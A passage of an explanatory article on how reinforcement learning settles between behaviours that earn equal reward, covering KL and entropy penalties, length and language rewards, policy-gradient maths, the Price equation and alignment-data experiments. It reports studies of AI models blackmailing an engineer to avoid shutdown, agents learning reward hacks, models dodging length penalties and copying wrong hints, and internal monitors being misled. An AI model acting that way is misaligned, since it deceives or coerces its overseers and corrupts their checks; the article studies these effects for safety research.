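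The reference model therefore determines the balance between behaviours that the reward scores equally, at least on the prompts used in training. Pre-training, demonstrations and other earlier stages produced that model, and the penalty preserves their influence. The KL optimum keeps the ratio between two tied policies fixed, whereas the more common one kept gaining on the other in the idealised mixture that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, which had no such penalty.

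Developers sometimes use a very small weight. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes using a coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. At that weight, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000, so the reference has almost no influence where rewards differ. In theory, responses with equal rewards keep their original relative odds despite the small weight and the replacements, because each new reference has the same ratio as the old one. Real training samples only some responses and can stop short of the optimum, so the ratios may still drift.

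*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six weights for a penalty that keeps a small language model close to its starting point. On a task called PantryPlan, the untrained model already produced varied solutions, scoring 0.91 on the paper's diversity measure. After training with a penalty weight of 0.3, the model scored 0.93 and found a valid solution within eight attempts 83% of the time, slightly more often than with a rival method that rehearses solutions discovered during training. On a mathematical task, the same weight resulted in only 21% success within eight attempts, compared with 82% for the rival method. The penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, varied or not, and can prevent the model from learning the task.

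### Paying for randomness

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first part, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$, is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are and is highest when all choices are equally likely. The second part pulls the policy towards outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. Many training recipes for games and robots add an entropy bonus alone, so that the agent keeps trying different actions instead of settling early on a mediocre strategy.

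Designers usually think of this bonus as an aid to exploration, but it also changes the best policy for as long as it remains in the objective. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give a small example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. An agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one, and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

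The task reward is 2 points higher in the good state. But the agent can choose actions at random from the whole range in the bad state, compared with only a tenth of it in the good state. With a bonus weight of 1, the extra randomness adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 points, so the bad state has the higher total. An agent trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, learned to choose the bad state, while one trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) without the bonus learned to choose the good one.

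The paper also proves that one can add states to any task with continuous actions that leave the truly best policy unchanged but make the bonus-maximising policy as bad as possible. Such constructions are artificial, so the researchers also compared SAC and PPO in simulated control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at controlling a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. When the vehicle began to leave its path, PPO braked and steered it back, while SAC steered it further away, towards states where many actions looked about equally good.

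Because the two algorithms differ in more than the bonus, stronger evidence comes from a modified SAC that ignored the bonus wherever it distorted the agent's estimates too much. This change mostly corrected the vehicle and the quadrotor. In three other tasks, the ordinary bonus helped by leading the agent to try moves that looked poor at the time, such as a hopping robot's risky forward lean, but resulted in better policies.

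At every step, a language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, almost all of them wrong, and an entropy bonus raises the probability of these unlikely tokens. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives an upper bound on the reward lost this way. With bonus weight $\lambda$, vocabulary size $|A|$ and response length $H$, the bound includes a term of $\lambda H \ln |A|$ if only one response is ideal. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that term is about $11{,}500\lambda$, so keeping it below 0.1 requires a weight under 0.00001.

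This is a worst case, but it fits Shen's report of little or no gain from the standard bonus in mathematical training. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) shows a run in which the bonus drove the model to choose tokens uniformly at random. Shen's alternative applies the bonus only among the tokens to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

### Paying for brevity

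Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which takes time and money, so developers often penalise length. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.05. A thousand-token check that corrects 3% of answers then adds 0.03 on average but subtracts 0.05, so the best policy skips it, although the task reward alone would favour it.

Measured effects fit this pattern. In *Leash* (2025), training with an adjustable length penalty cut a small model's use of words such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" by about 60%. The researchers consider most of the lost checking redundant. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains an agent to judge computer code, a constant penalty first improved results by preventing timeouts. Mean reward peaked at 0.777, when the median response had shrunk from 25,900 tokens to 17,200. By the time it reached 12,900 tokens,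 the reward had fallen to 0.755 and the agent was taking 7 turns per task instead of 10. The researchers linked the decline to weaker verification and now switch the penalty on and off during training.

The effects also reach other tasks. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 2,223 competition maths problems with three kinds of length pressure. One cut responses off at a fixed limit, another set a target length in each prompt, and the third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same problem. They then gave the models unrelated decisions to make, such as predicting from medical records whether a patient had diabetes.

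Before training with length targets, one model relied almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, answering yes for every patient in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After the training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes 91% of the time for diabetic patients, about half the time for prediabetic ones and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the share of answers matching the most common one fell from 99.4% to 83.5%. The model still named glucose as the main factor in its written reasoning, but that reasoning had become a much poorer guide to its answers.

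Across all seven decision tasks, the reasoning became significantly less useful for predicting the model's answers in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the answers were less consistent. But on a bank-marketing task, one model's consistency rose from 75% to about 84%. The models did not become more likely to give in to a user's views. These results are good evidence that length pressure in one subject can alter decisions in another, but it is hard to describe erratic predictions, such as those about diabetes, as a new goal.

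Lamparth and colleagues found a more systematic shift when they trained a small Llama model on a learned reward for good answers minus a length penalty. They set the penalty at 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens and did four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open factual questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

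They call this reward bias substitution. A learned reward responds to several surface features of an answer, and if length no longer raises the reward, training can push the model further toward another feature, such as a confident tone. Hedges also use up tokens, so part of the shift toward confidence, which the task did not call for, may simply come from shortening answers.

Models can satisfy a length penalty without shortening their reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese is written without the spaces that a program uses to count words. Penalties on the content of the reasoning, rather than its length, can change what a model writes more than what it does.

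### Format and language

Reasoning models commonly earn a small reward for putting their working and their answer in the right places. R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, earned a format reward for enclosing its reasoning in special tags, and this reward had the same weight as the one for a correct answer. The format makes answers easy to check automatically and barely restricts what the model can write. But a format is easier to learn than mathematics, and Shen notes that a model can get stuck producing the correct format with wrong answers.

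Language rewards conflict more directly with the task reward. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one piece of reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, language mixing grew steadily worse without this reward. Adding the reward kept mixing under control, with about the same performance on maths and slightly worse performance on coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

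The importance of this choice is clearer in languages with less training data. In *Think Natively* (2025), a model trained only for accuracy on multilingual questions had the highest accuracy of all the methods but scored 0.0 on answering in the user's language, because it had learned to respond in English. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) likewise found that enforcing the question's language significantly reduced performance. In one example, a model free to mix German and English solved a German problem, while a model restricted to German made logical errors.

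*Think Natively* added a language-consistency reward and a reward for reasoning that matched good English reasoning, and reported better accuracy and consistency. But *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that the same method often produced poor target-language text full of English and Chinese words. A program set the reward by making one yes-or-no judgement about the whole response, so the model could pass by including just enough of the right language. Yang and colleagues make the general point that every added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

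### How a style reward spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins. OpenAI first noticed the habit after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. After the next clear increase, with GPT-5.4, it found that the mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times higher than elsewhere.

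The playful instructions explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, a separate reward for the Nerdy style often unintentionally favored the creature words too. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without these words, and the responses that used them scored higher on this reward in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

The model received the style reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, their use also rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

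OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in its coding tool, Codex.

The first part of this spread was possible because a real model uses the same network for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. The KL formula doesn't capture this because it applies to each prompt separately, which implies that a reward present only with the Nerdy instructions should leave responses to other prompts unchanged. Reusing outputs also made the habit part of the starting model for the next round of training, and a KL penalty tends to preserve such habits when they don't affect the reward.

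This explanation is the company's own reconstruction, and its account doesn't describe retraining a model without the style reward for comparison. The explanation is still convincing because the reward's preferences, the affected setting and the timing match. A verbal habit such as favoring the word "goblin" is a trait, meaning a measurable property of a model's outputs. It is barely a goal, but more important traits could arise in the same way.

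### Auxiliary prediction tasks

A prediction task trains the agent's network to predict something about its surroundings through a separate output, without adding any reward. Errors in that prediction adjust the network's internal features, which the policy also uses. In 2016 Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind made such tasks popular with an agent called UNREAL. One of its tasks was to predict from a few recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. On a set of three-dimensional maze games, UNREAL learned about ten times faster on average than the same agent without its auxiliary tasks.

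The KL penalty and the entropy bonus depend on the probabilities of actions, so they can change which policy scores best. A prediction loss depends only on the predictions, so adding it doesn't change which policy scores best if the network is large enough to both predict and choose actions well.

The loss can still affect which of several policies that earn equal reward the agent learns. For example, the agent trained only on red crosses could also be trained to predict the object's colour in the next frame. If the network also sees other colours during this prediction training, colour becomes a strong feature that is easy to use, and "go to red things" may be easier to learn than "go to crosses". Predicting the object's outline might have the opposite effect. Both agents would earn full reward in training, but they would choose different objects when faced with a red ring and a blue cross.

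That example is hypothetical, and the evidence for it is indirect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's colour-channel explanation suggests that features can determine preferences, but their experiment had no prediction task. The agent that followed an expert bot between coloured spheres did have a prediction task, but it could not learn the sphere task without it, so that result concerns the agent's ability as much as its goals.

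Researchers could directly test whether prediction tasks change an agent's goals by training two agents to the same score with different prediction tasks, then comparing their choices in situations where the candidate goals conflict. No such comparisons exist yet, so the evidence that prediction tasks speed up learning is much stronger than the evidence that they change goals.

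## How training chooses between behaviours that earn the same reward

When two behaviours earn the same reward, the usual training algorithms still tend to favour the one the agent already shows more often, because they strengthen each behaviour in proportion to its frequency.

### Probability times advantage

Take an agent that chooses among a few actions in a single situation. It keeps a score $\eta_i$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

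$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

A language model picks its next token in the same way, except that a network computes the scores. The agent's average reward is $\bar R = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$. Policy-gradient training changes each score at a rate equal to the slope of $\bar R$ with respect to that score. Raising $\eta_i$ slightly makes action $i$ more probable and every other action less so, and the slope works out to

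$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, or how much better it does than the agent's current average. Each score therefore changes by the action's probability times its advantage. The probability is a factor because raising the score of an action the agent almost never takes barely affects the average reward.

Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 6% and 4%, while a third earns nothing and starts at 90%. The average reward is initially 0.1.

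| Action | Probability | Advantage | Change in score per unit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action A | 6% | 0.9 | +0.054 |
| Good action B | 4% | 0.9 | +0.036 |
| Bad action | 90% | −0.1 | −0.090 |

The logarithm of the ratio between A and B is the difference between their scores, so it grows at 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 per unit time. In general, for two actions that tie for the best reward $r^*$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(r^* - \bar R)$$

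Both factors are positive as long as A is ahead and the agent still fails sometimes, so A's lead can only grow. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for their idealised mixture of policies by tracking $u_i = e^{-\eta_i}$ instead of the scores themselves. They showed that the difference $u_B - u_A$ never changes for two tied actions. The changes in all the scores also add up to zero, so the product of the three $u$ values stays fixed too. With these two constants, it's possible to follow the example through the rest of training:

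| Total success | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 90% | 73% | 17% |
| 99% | 91% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 3% |

Action B becomes rarer late in training, even though it always earns full reward. Barzdukas and colleagues left open how actions with equal reward eventually divide the probability in general, but in this example A takes all of it. As the bad action's probability falls to zero, its $u$ grows without limit, so the product $u_A u_B$ must shrink to zero. Since $u_B$ always exceeds $u_A$ by the same amount, only $u_A$ can approach zero, and the ratio $\pi_A/\pi_B = u_B/u_A$ grows without limit.

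This outcome depends on the learning algorithm as well as the tie. A variant called the natural gradient changes each score by its advantage alone, without multiplying by the probability. A and B then rise together and end at 60% and 40%, the same split that a KL penalty would preserve. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, among the policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours those with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the example, the closest fully successful policy is the 60–40 split, with a divergence of 2.30, compared with 2.81 for always choosing A and 3.22 for always choosing B. The ordinary gradient ends at always choosing A, which is closer to the starting model than always choosing B but not as close as the 60–40 split.

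### Chance, and shortcuts that pay more

The equation above uses the exact slope, which real training can only estimate from a batch of sampled outputs. In 2026, the research organisation Geodesic published a set of toy models that include this sampling. One of them has two equally good actions that start with equal probabilities. These would stay equal if training used the exact slope, but with sampling, one action happens to turn up more often at first, gets a larger boost, and is then more likely to turn up again. Twenty runs from the same start ended with different probabilities for the two actions, and the spread was wider with small batches and large steps.

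Chance can also overturn a small lead. If action A starts with a probability of 6% and action B with 4%, a first batch of eight outputs contains more of A about 31% of the time and more of B about 19% of the time. In the remaining half, neither gains on the other. This would fit Ramanauskas and Şimşek's finding that agents with different random seeds preferred different objects, although they proposed a more specific cause.

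An early lead can even keep a behaviour ahead of one that earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an agent can do a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or use a hack that always collects the reward. If it starts with 8% faithful attempts, 2% hacks and 90% failures, the average reward is 0.084. The score for faithful work therefore rises at first at a rate of 0.08 × 0.716 = 0.057, and the score for hacking at only 0.02 × 0.916 = 0.018. In a numerical solution of the equations, faithful work reaches about 95% of outputs after 40 units of time.

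Faithful work's early lead doesn't last. Once nearly all outputs are faithful, the average reward is about 0.8, which leaves hacking with an advantage of 0.2. When hacking makes up 3% of outputs, its score rises by only 0.006 per unit, but it keeps rising, and hacking overtakes faithful work after roughly 250 units. Geodesic found the same pattern in an agent with a favourable start, which learned the faithful solution first and then the hack after enough further training. With sampling, some starts that looked safe under the exact slope also led to early hacking in some runs.

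Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the delay in reaching the best output has no upper limit. They consider one best output, one mediocre output that starts out more likely, and a set of bad ones. Training first concentrates on the mediocre output, while the best one loses probability. The rarer the best output is at the start, the longer this phase lasts. They also show that training goes straight to the best output if the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre one the lowest reward, so an error in the reward can speed up learning.

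They also showed that the toy model's reassuring result, that training eventually finds the highest reward, can fail in a network. The result holds if each action's score is independent, but in a network, an update that favours one output also changes the scores of others. If favouring the mediocre output lowers the best one's score, the policy may never reach the best one.

Shang and colleagues tested this in practice on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by adding two instructions to every prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. When the instructions were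 similarly difficult, both rewards tended to work. For some uneven pairs, however, the half points worked well and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so starting probabilities are not the only thing that matters. A designer might add half points purely to help the model learn, but in these experiments they sometimes determined which instructions it learned to follow.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

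The mathematics also applies when the competing options are internal patterns rather than visible actions. Geodesic applied it to a mixture of such patterns, each of which produces actions with certain probabilities. An ineffective pattern mostly fails. An aligned pattern and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training, but only the aligned pattern also succeeds outside it. Training raises a pattern's weight according to the reward its actions earn. Since the aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same reward, whichever starts with more weight comes to dominate.

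The researchers ran this model from three starting mixtures. All three runs had identical training-success curves, but only the one that began with more of the aligned pattern generalised well. Geodesic stresses that these models illustrate what might happen and do not prove that it happens in language models.

The closest test of a tie in language models is an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues with three invented characters. The 2024 character answers questions labelled with years up to 2024 and refuses later ones, and the 2025 and 2026 characters do the same with their own years. Of the fine-tuning examples, 80% came from the 2024 character, 15% from the 2025 character and 5% from the 2026 character. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer these questions, so they earn the same reward.

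The 2025 character, which had the head start, ended up with 81% of responses, leaving at most 19% for the 2026 character. That is a ratio of at least 4.3 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the examples. The theory predicts this, but the difference is modest and the model's own ratio after fine-tuning may not have been exactly 3 to 1, so the result is stronger evidence that an early lead survives than that it grows. A second round on questions labelled 2026, which only the 2026 character answers, raised that character to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout because none of the characters answered them.

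In the original Alice and Bob experiment, the model announced which character it was using. A variant removed the names. In its fine-tuning examples, reasoning in English was paired with correct answers to A-labelled questions and refusals to answer B-labelled ones, and reasoning in Chinese was paired with the reverse. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final answers to B-labelled questions.

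| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in Chinese, label B | 42% | 97% |
| Answers correctly, label B | 38% | 87% |
| Reasons in Chinese, label A | 40% | 95% |
| Answers correctly, label A | 55% | 11% |

The reward never depended on the language, and no training question carried label A. The KL penalty in training applied only to B-labelled prompts and did not stop the change under label A.

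Barzdukas and colleagues also replaced the labels with real questions of two kinds, reading comprehension and school science. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy there from 17% to 34%, while accuracy in science fell from 37% to zero. With the original labels, a 27-billion-parameter model behaved like the 1-billion-parameter one. In every version, however, the researchers had built the link between behaviours into the examples beforehand. Ordinary models get their starting probabilities from pre-training, demonstrations and other text, and the links among their behaviours are harder to see. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from ordinary training, reporting that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that models learned in pre-training.

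### The Price equation

The gradient equation tracks each competing behaviour separately, which is impractical for a language model because it has almost endless possible responses. An alternative is to track a single trait across all of them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for this and shows that it is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how a trait's average value changes between generations.

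Each pair of prompt and response has a trait score $s$, for instance 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average score, weighted by how probable the model makes each response. A training update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $\omega$, which is above 1 if the response becomes more likely. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of $\omega$, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1.

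The trait score of a given response may itself change from $s$ to $s + \Delta s$. The new trait level is then the old average of $\omega(s + \Delta s)$, and subtracting the old level gives

$$\Delta T = \big(\mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s]\big) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The bracket equals the covariance because the average of $\omega$ is 1. This covariance is the selection term. Selection makes a trait more common if the responses that have it gain probability on the whole. The remaining term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a fixed response. It is zero for any trait an observer can read off the text, such as agreeing with the user, because the same text has the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

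Suppose half of all responses have some trait, and an update multiplies the probability of responses with the trait by 1.2 and of those without it by 0.8. The average of $\omega s$ is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the average of $s$ is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The share of responses with the trait rises from 50% to 60%.

This calculation doesn't depend on why those responses gained probability. The trait may have earned the reward, or it may just be common among responses that earned it for another reason. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training amplifies or suppresses it anyway. They compare this to the foxes that Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred from 1959 onwards. He selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

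They first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned reward, and some also had a trait that did not affect reward. Training made the trait more common if it was more common among high-quality responses, and rarer if it was more common among low-quality ones.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. It answered four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Except in a control condition, each prompt also contained a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Soubki and colleagues trained three models per condition for 100 updates, with 16 new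 questions in each update and eight responses to each question.

The test for hint-following used 512 further questions, each asked with two different wrong hints. A model's score was how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose the same option when the hint suggested another wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it tends to choose option B, and one that always copies them scores 1.

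Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. All six conditions used the same reward function, which always scored answers correctly. They differed only in the reliability of the hints in the training questions.

Unlike floppy ears, which spread without contributing anything, following the hint helped the model earn reward in training, even though it wasn't part of the reward function. When hints are right 75% of the time, a model that copies every hint earns 0.75 per question, against 0.25 for guessing, and a model this small may not do much better by calculating. When hints are right 25% of the time, copying is no better than guessing, and at 10% it is worse, which fits the results. In this respect the experiment resembles CoinRun,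 where "go right" and "get the coin" both earned reward. But copying hints that are usually right earns more than calculating for any model that calculates badly, so the experiment doesn't isolate what happens when two behaviours earn exactly the same reward.

The researchers also estimated the selection term after each update. They sampled responses from the old model and set $\omega$ to each response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The sum of these estimates over 100 updates matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033 in every condition. Because the Price equation is true by definition, this agreement confirms that a modest sample of responses is enough to estimate the selection term, but it isn't evidence for any particular theory of why the models changed.

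The equation takes $\omega$ as given. An auditor could have used it to account exactly for the spread of goblins beyond OpenAI's Nerdy setting, but would still have needed to know how training on one kind of prompt changed the network's behaviour on another.

That carry-over can be broad. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. It then behaved more selfishly in other tests too, including one in which a player decides how to divide money with a stranger. The reward favoured selfish play in the game but did not depend on behaviour in the other tests.

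### Traits inside the network

A trait can also be something inside the model. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school maths problems, again rewarding only correct answers, and tracked features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. Before training, they picked 15 of the 32,768 features in one layer: the five whose activity correlated most strongly with correct answers, the five most strongly correlated with wrong answers, and five controls correlated with neither.

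Training updated only the layers after the measured one, so a fixed response always produced the same feature activity and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers became less active, mostly in the first three to five updates. The controls stayed close to where they began, with some temporary changes. Across single updates, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

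A correlation measured before training predicted which way a feature would move, but not how far or for how long. The features levelled off early, but the share of correct answers in the training batches kept rising long afterwards, from 16% at the start of training to 63% at the end.

When the researchers trained every layer, the model's internal response to a fixed text could change as well. The transmission term was on average 55% as large as the total change for features associated with correct answers, but only 2% as large for features associated with wrong answers.

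Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's level by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the measured level fell by 0.05. The model produced more of the text that had originally activated the feature, but that text now activated it less. Someone tracking only the overall level would have concluded that training was working against the feature. The first estimates depended heavily on a few of the 512 sampled responses, but fresh samples confirmed the opposite signs in all three runs.

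When someone monitors an undesirable trait by watching one direction in a model's internal activity, a falling reading could mean that the trait is disappearing or that the network now represents it differently. Soubki and colleagues suggest rechecking such measurements at each saved version of the model, since freezing half the network would rarely be practical in real training.

### Describing a change and predicting it

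The models in these experiments had 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 100 updates. The method should work on larger models because the equation holds for any model, but the experiments don't show which traits would hitchhike on rewarded behaviour in those models.

Forecasting a change is harder than accounting for one that has already happened, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update. A covariance measured now may also shrink or reverse as the mix of responses shifts. Soubki and colleagues note that a forecast would need a further theory of how the policy and the trait scores develop together, which they leave to future work.

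They suggest countering a trait that training is amplifying by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, but they did not test this. Such a penalty is itself a new shaping term, and Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length pushed a model towards overconfidence instead.

An auditor also has to choose a trait and a way to score it before using the equation. Soubki and colleagues had hint-following in mind when they designed their experiment, but OpenAI had no reason to count how often its models mentioned goblins until it had released one that did so too often.

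## Demonstrations, documents and training instructions

When two behaviours earn equal reward, the one that starts out more common tends to become dominant, so the source of the initial mix of behaviours matters. Game-playing agents often begin by copying human players. Language models train first on an enormous body of documents, then on a smaller set of example responses. During reinforcement learning, developers also attach instructions to the tasks. They can change the demonstrations, documents or instructions without changing the nominal reward.

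### Copying actions without the reasons

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains the agent to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in each state, just as supervised fine-tuning does with the tokens of example responses. This objective depends only on states and actions, not on why the demonstrator chose those actions.

Suppose a person demonstrates the red-cross maze and always heads for the centre first, because the cross is usually easy to reach from there. An agent could learn either to go to the cross, using the centre when it helps, or to visit the centre and then go to the cross. If the centre lay on a good route in every demonstration, both rules fit the demonstrations equally well. In a maze where the centre is a dead end, an agent that learned the second rule will still go there, because it has mistaken one of the demonstrator's subgoals for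 a goal.

Later reinforcement learning removes such a habit only if the habit lowers reward. Each wasted step in the maze reduces reward by 0.1, so enough practice in mazes where going to the centre wastes steps would probably get rid of the detour.

Designers sometimes deliberately let demonstrations keep influencing an agent after it has learned to imitate them. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned to imitate human games. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning but penalized it for drifting from the imitating policy, and some versions earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. StarCraft allows so many strategies that an agent exploring alone seldom finds the good ones, and the human games kept AlphaStar trying a range of sensible ones. The reward for winning was the same whether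 or not the play looked human, so the penalty and the extra reward separately influenced how AlphaStar played. It is hard to tell how much of its final style came from them rather than from what winning requires, because agents trained without human data were also much weaker.

### Adding the reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has compared demonstrations of good conduct that include reasons with ones that don't. In 2025 it had tested models from several companies as office agents in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had left a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chat, with no tools to use and no actions to take. They suggest that in the dilemmas the model fell back on what pre-training had led it to expect of an AI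 in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Their first remedy was to train on cases like the test. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to act unethically. For a second version, they generated the responses with an added instruction, for example to weigh ethical duties carefully and act openly, and deleted it before training. The model declined in these transcripts too, but it explained its values more often instead of simply ignoring the temptation. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight and asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer.

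| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two datasets demonstrate the same choice, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the responses. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning, meaning the explanation in the visible answer, since the model's private reasoning was switched off. The number of examples is an unlikely cause, because they got similar results after cutting a subset of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each. But the responses also differ in tone and thoroughness, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects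 of those differences from the effect of the reasoning.

The advice data achieved the same result as the largest set of near-test cases with about a 28th as many tokens. The model trained on it also did better on a broad automated assessment of conduct, whereas training on near-test cases had raised the test score without much improvement on that kind of assessment. Most of the benefit depended on one preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct rose back to 19%, even though the topics and questions were the same.

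A company ran these experiments on its own models, and the test covers only blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

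### Documents about how AIs behave

If models fall back on what they learned about AI from their training text, a developer could change that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving well when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

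The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests at people's expense. One set of scenarios came from articles and podcasts, and the researchers had written the synthetic documents around it. A second set came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the self-serving action before any assistant training.

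| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

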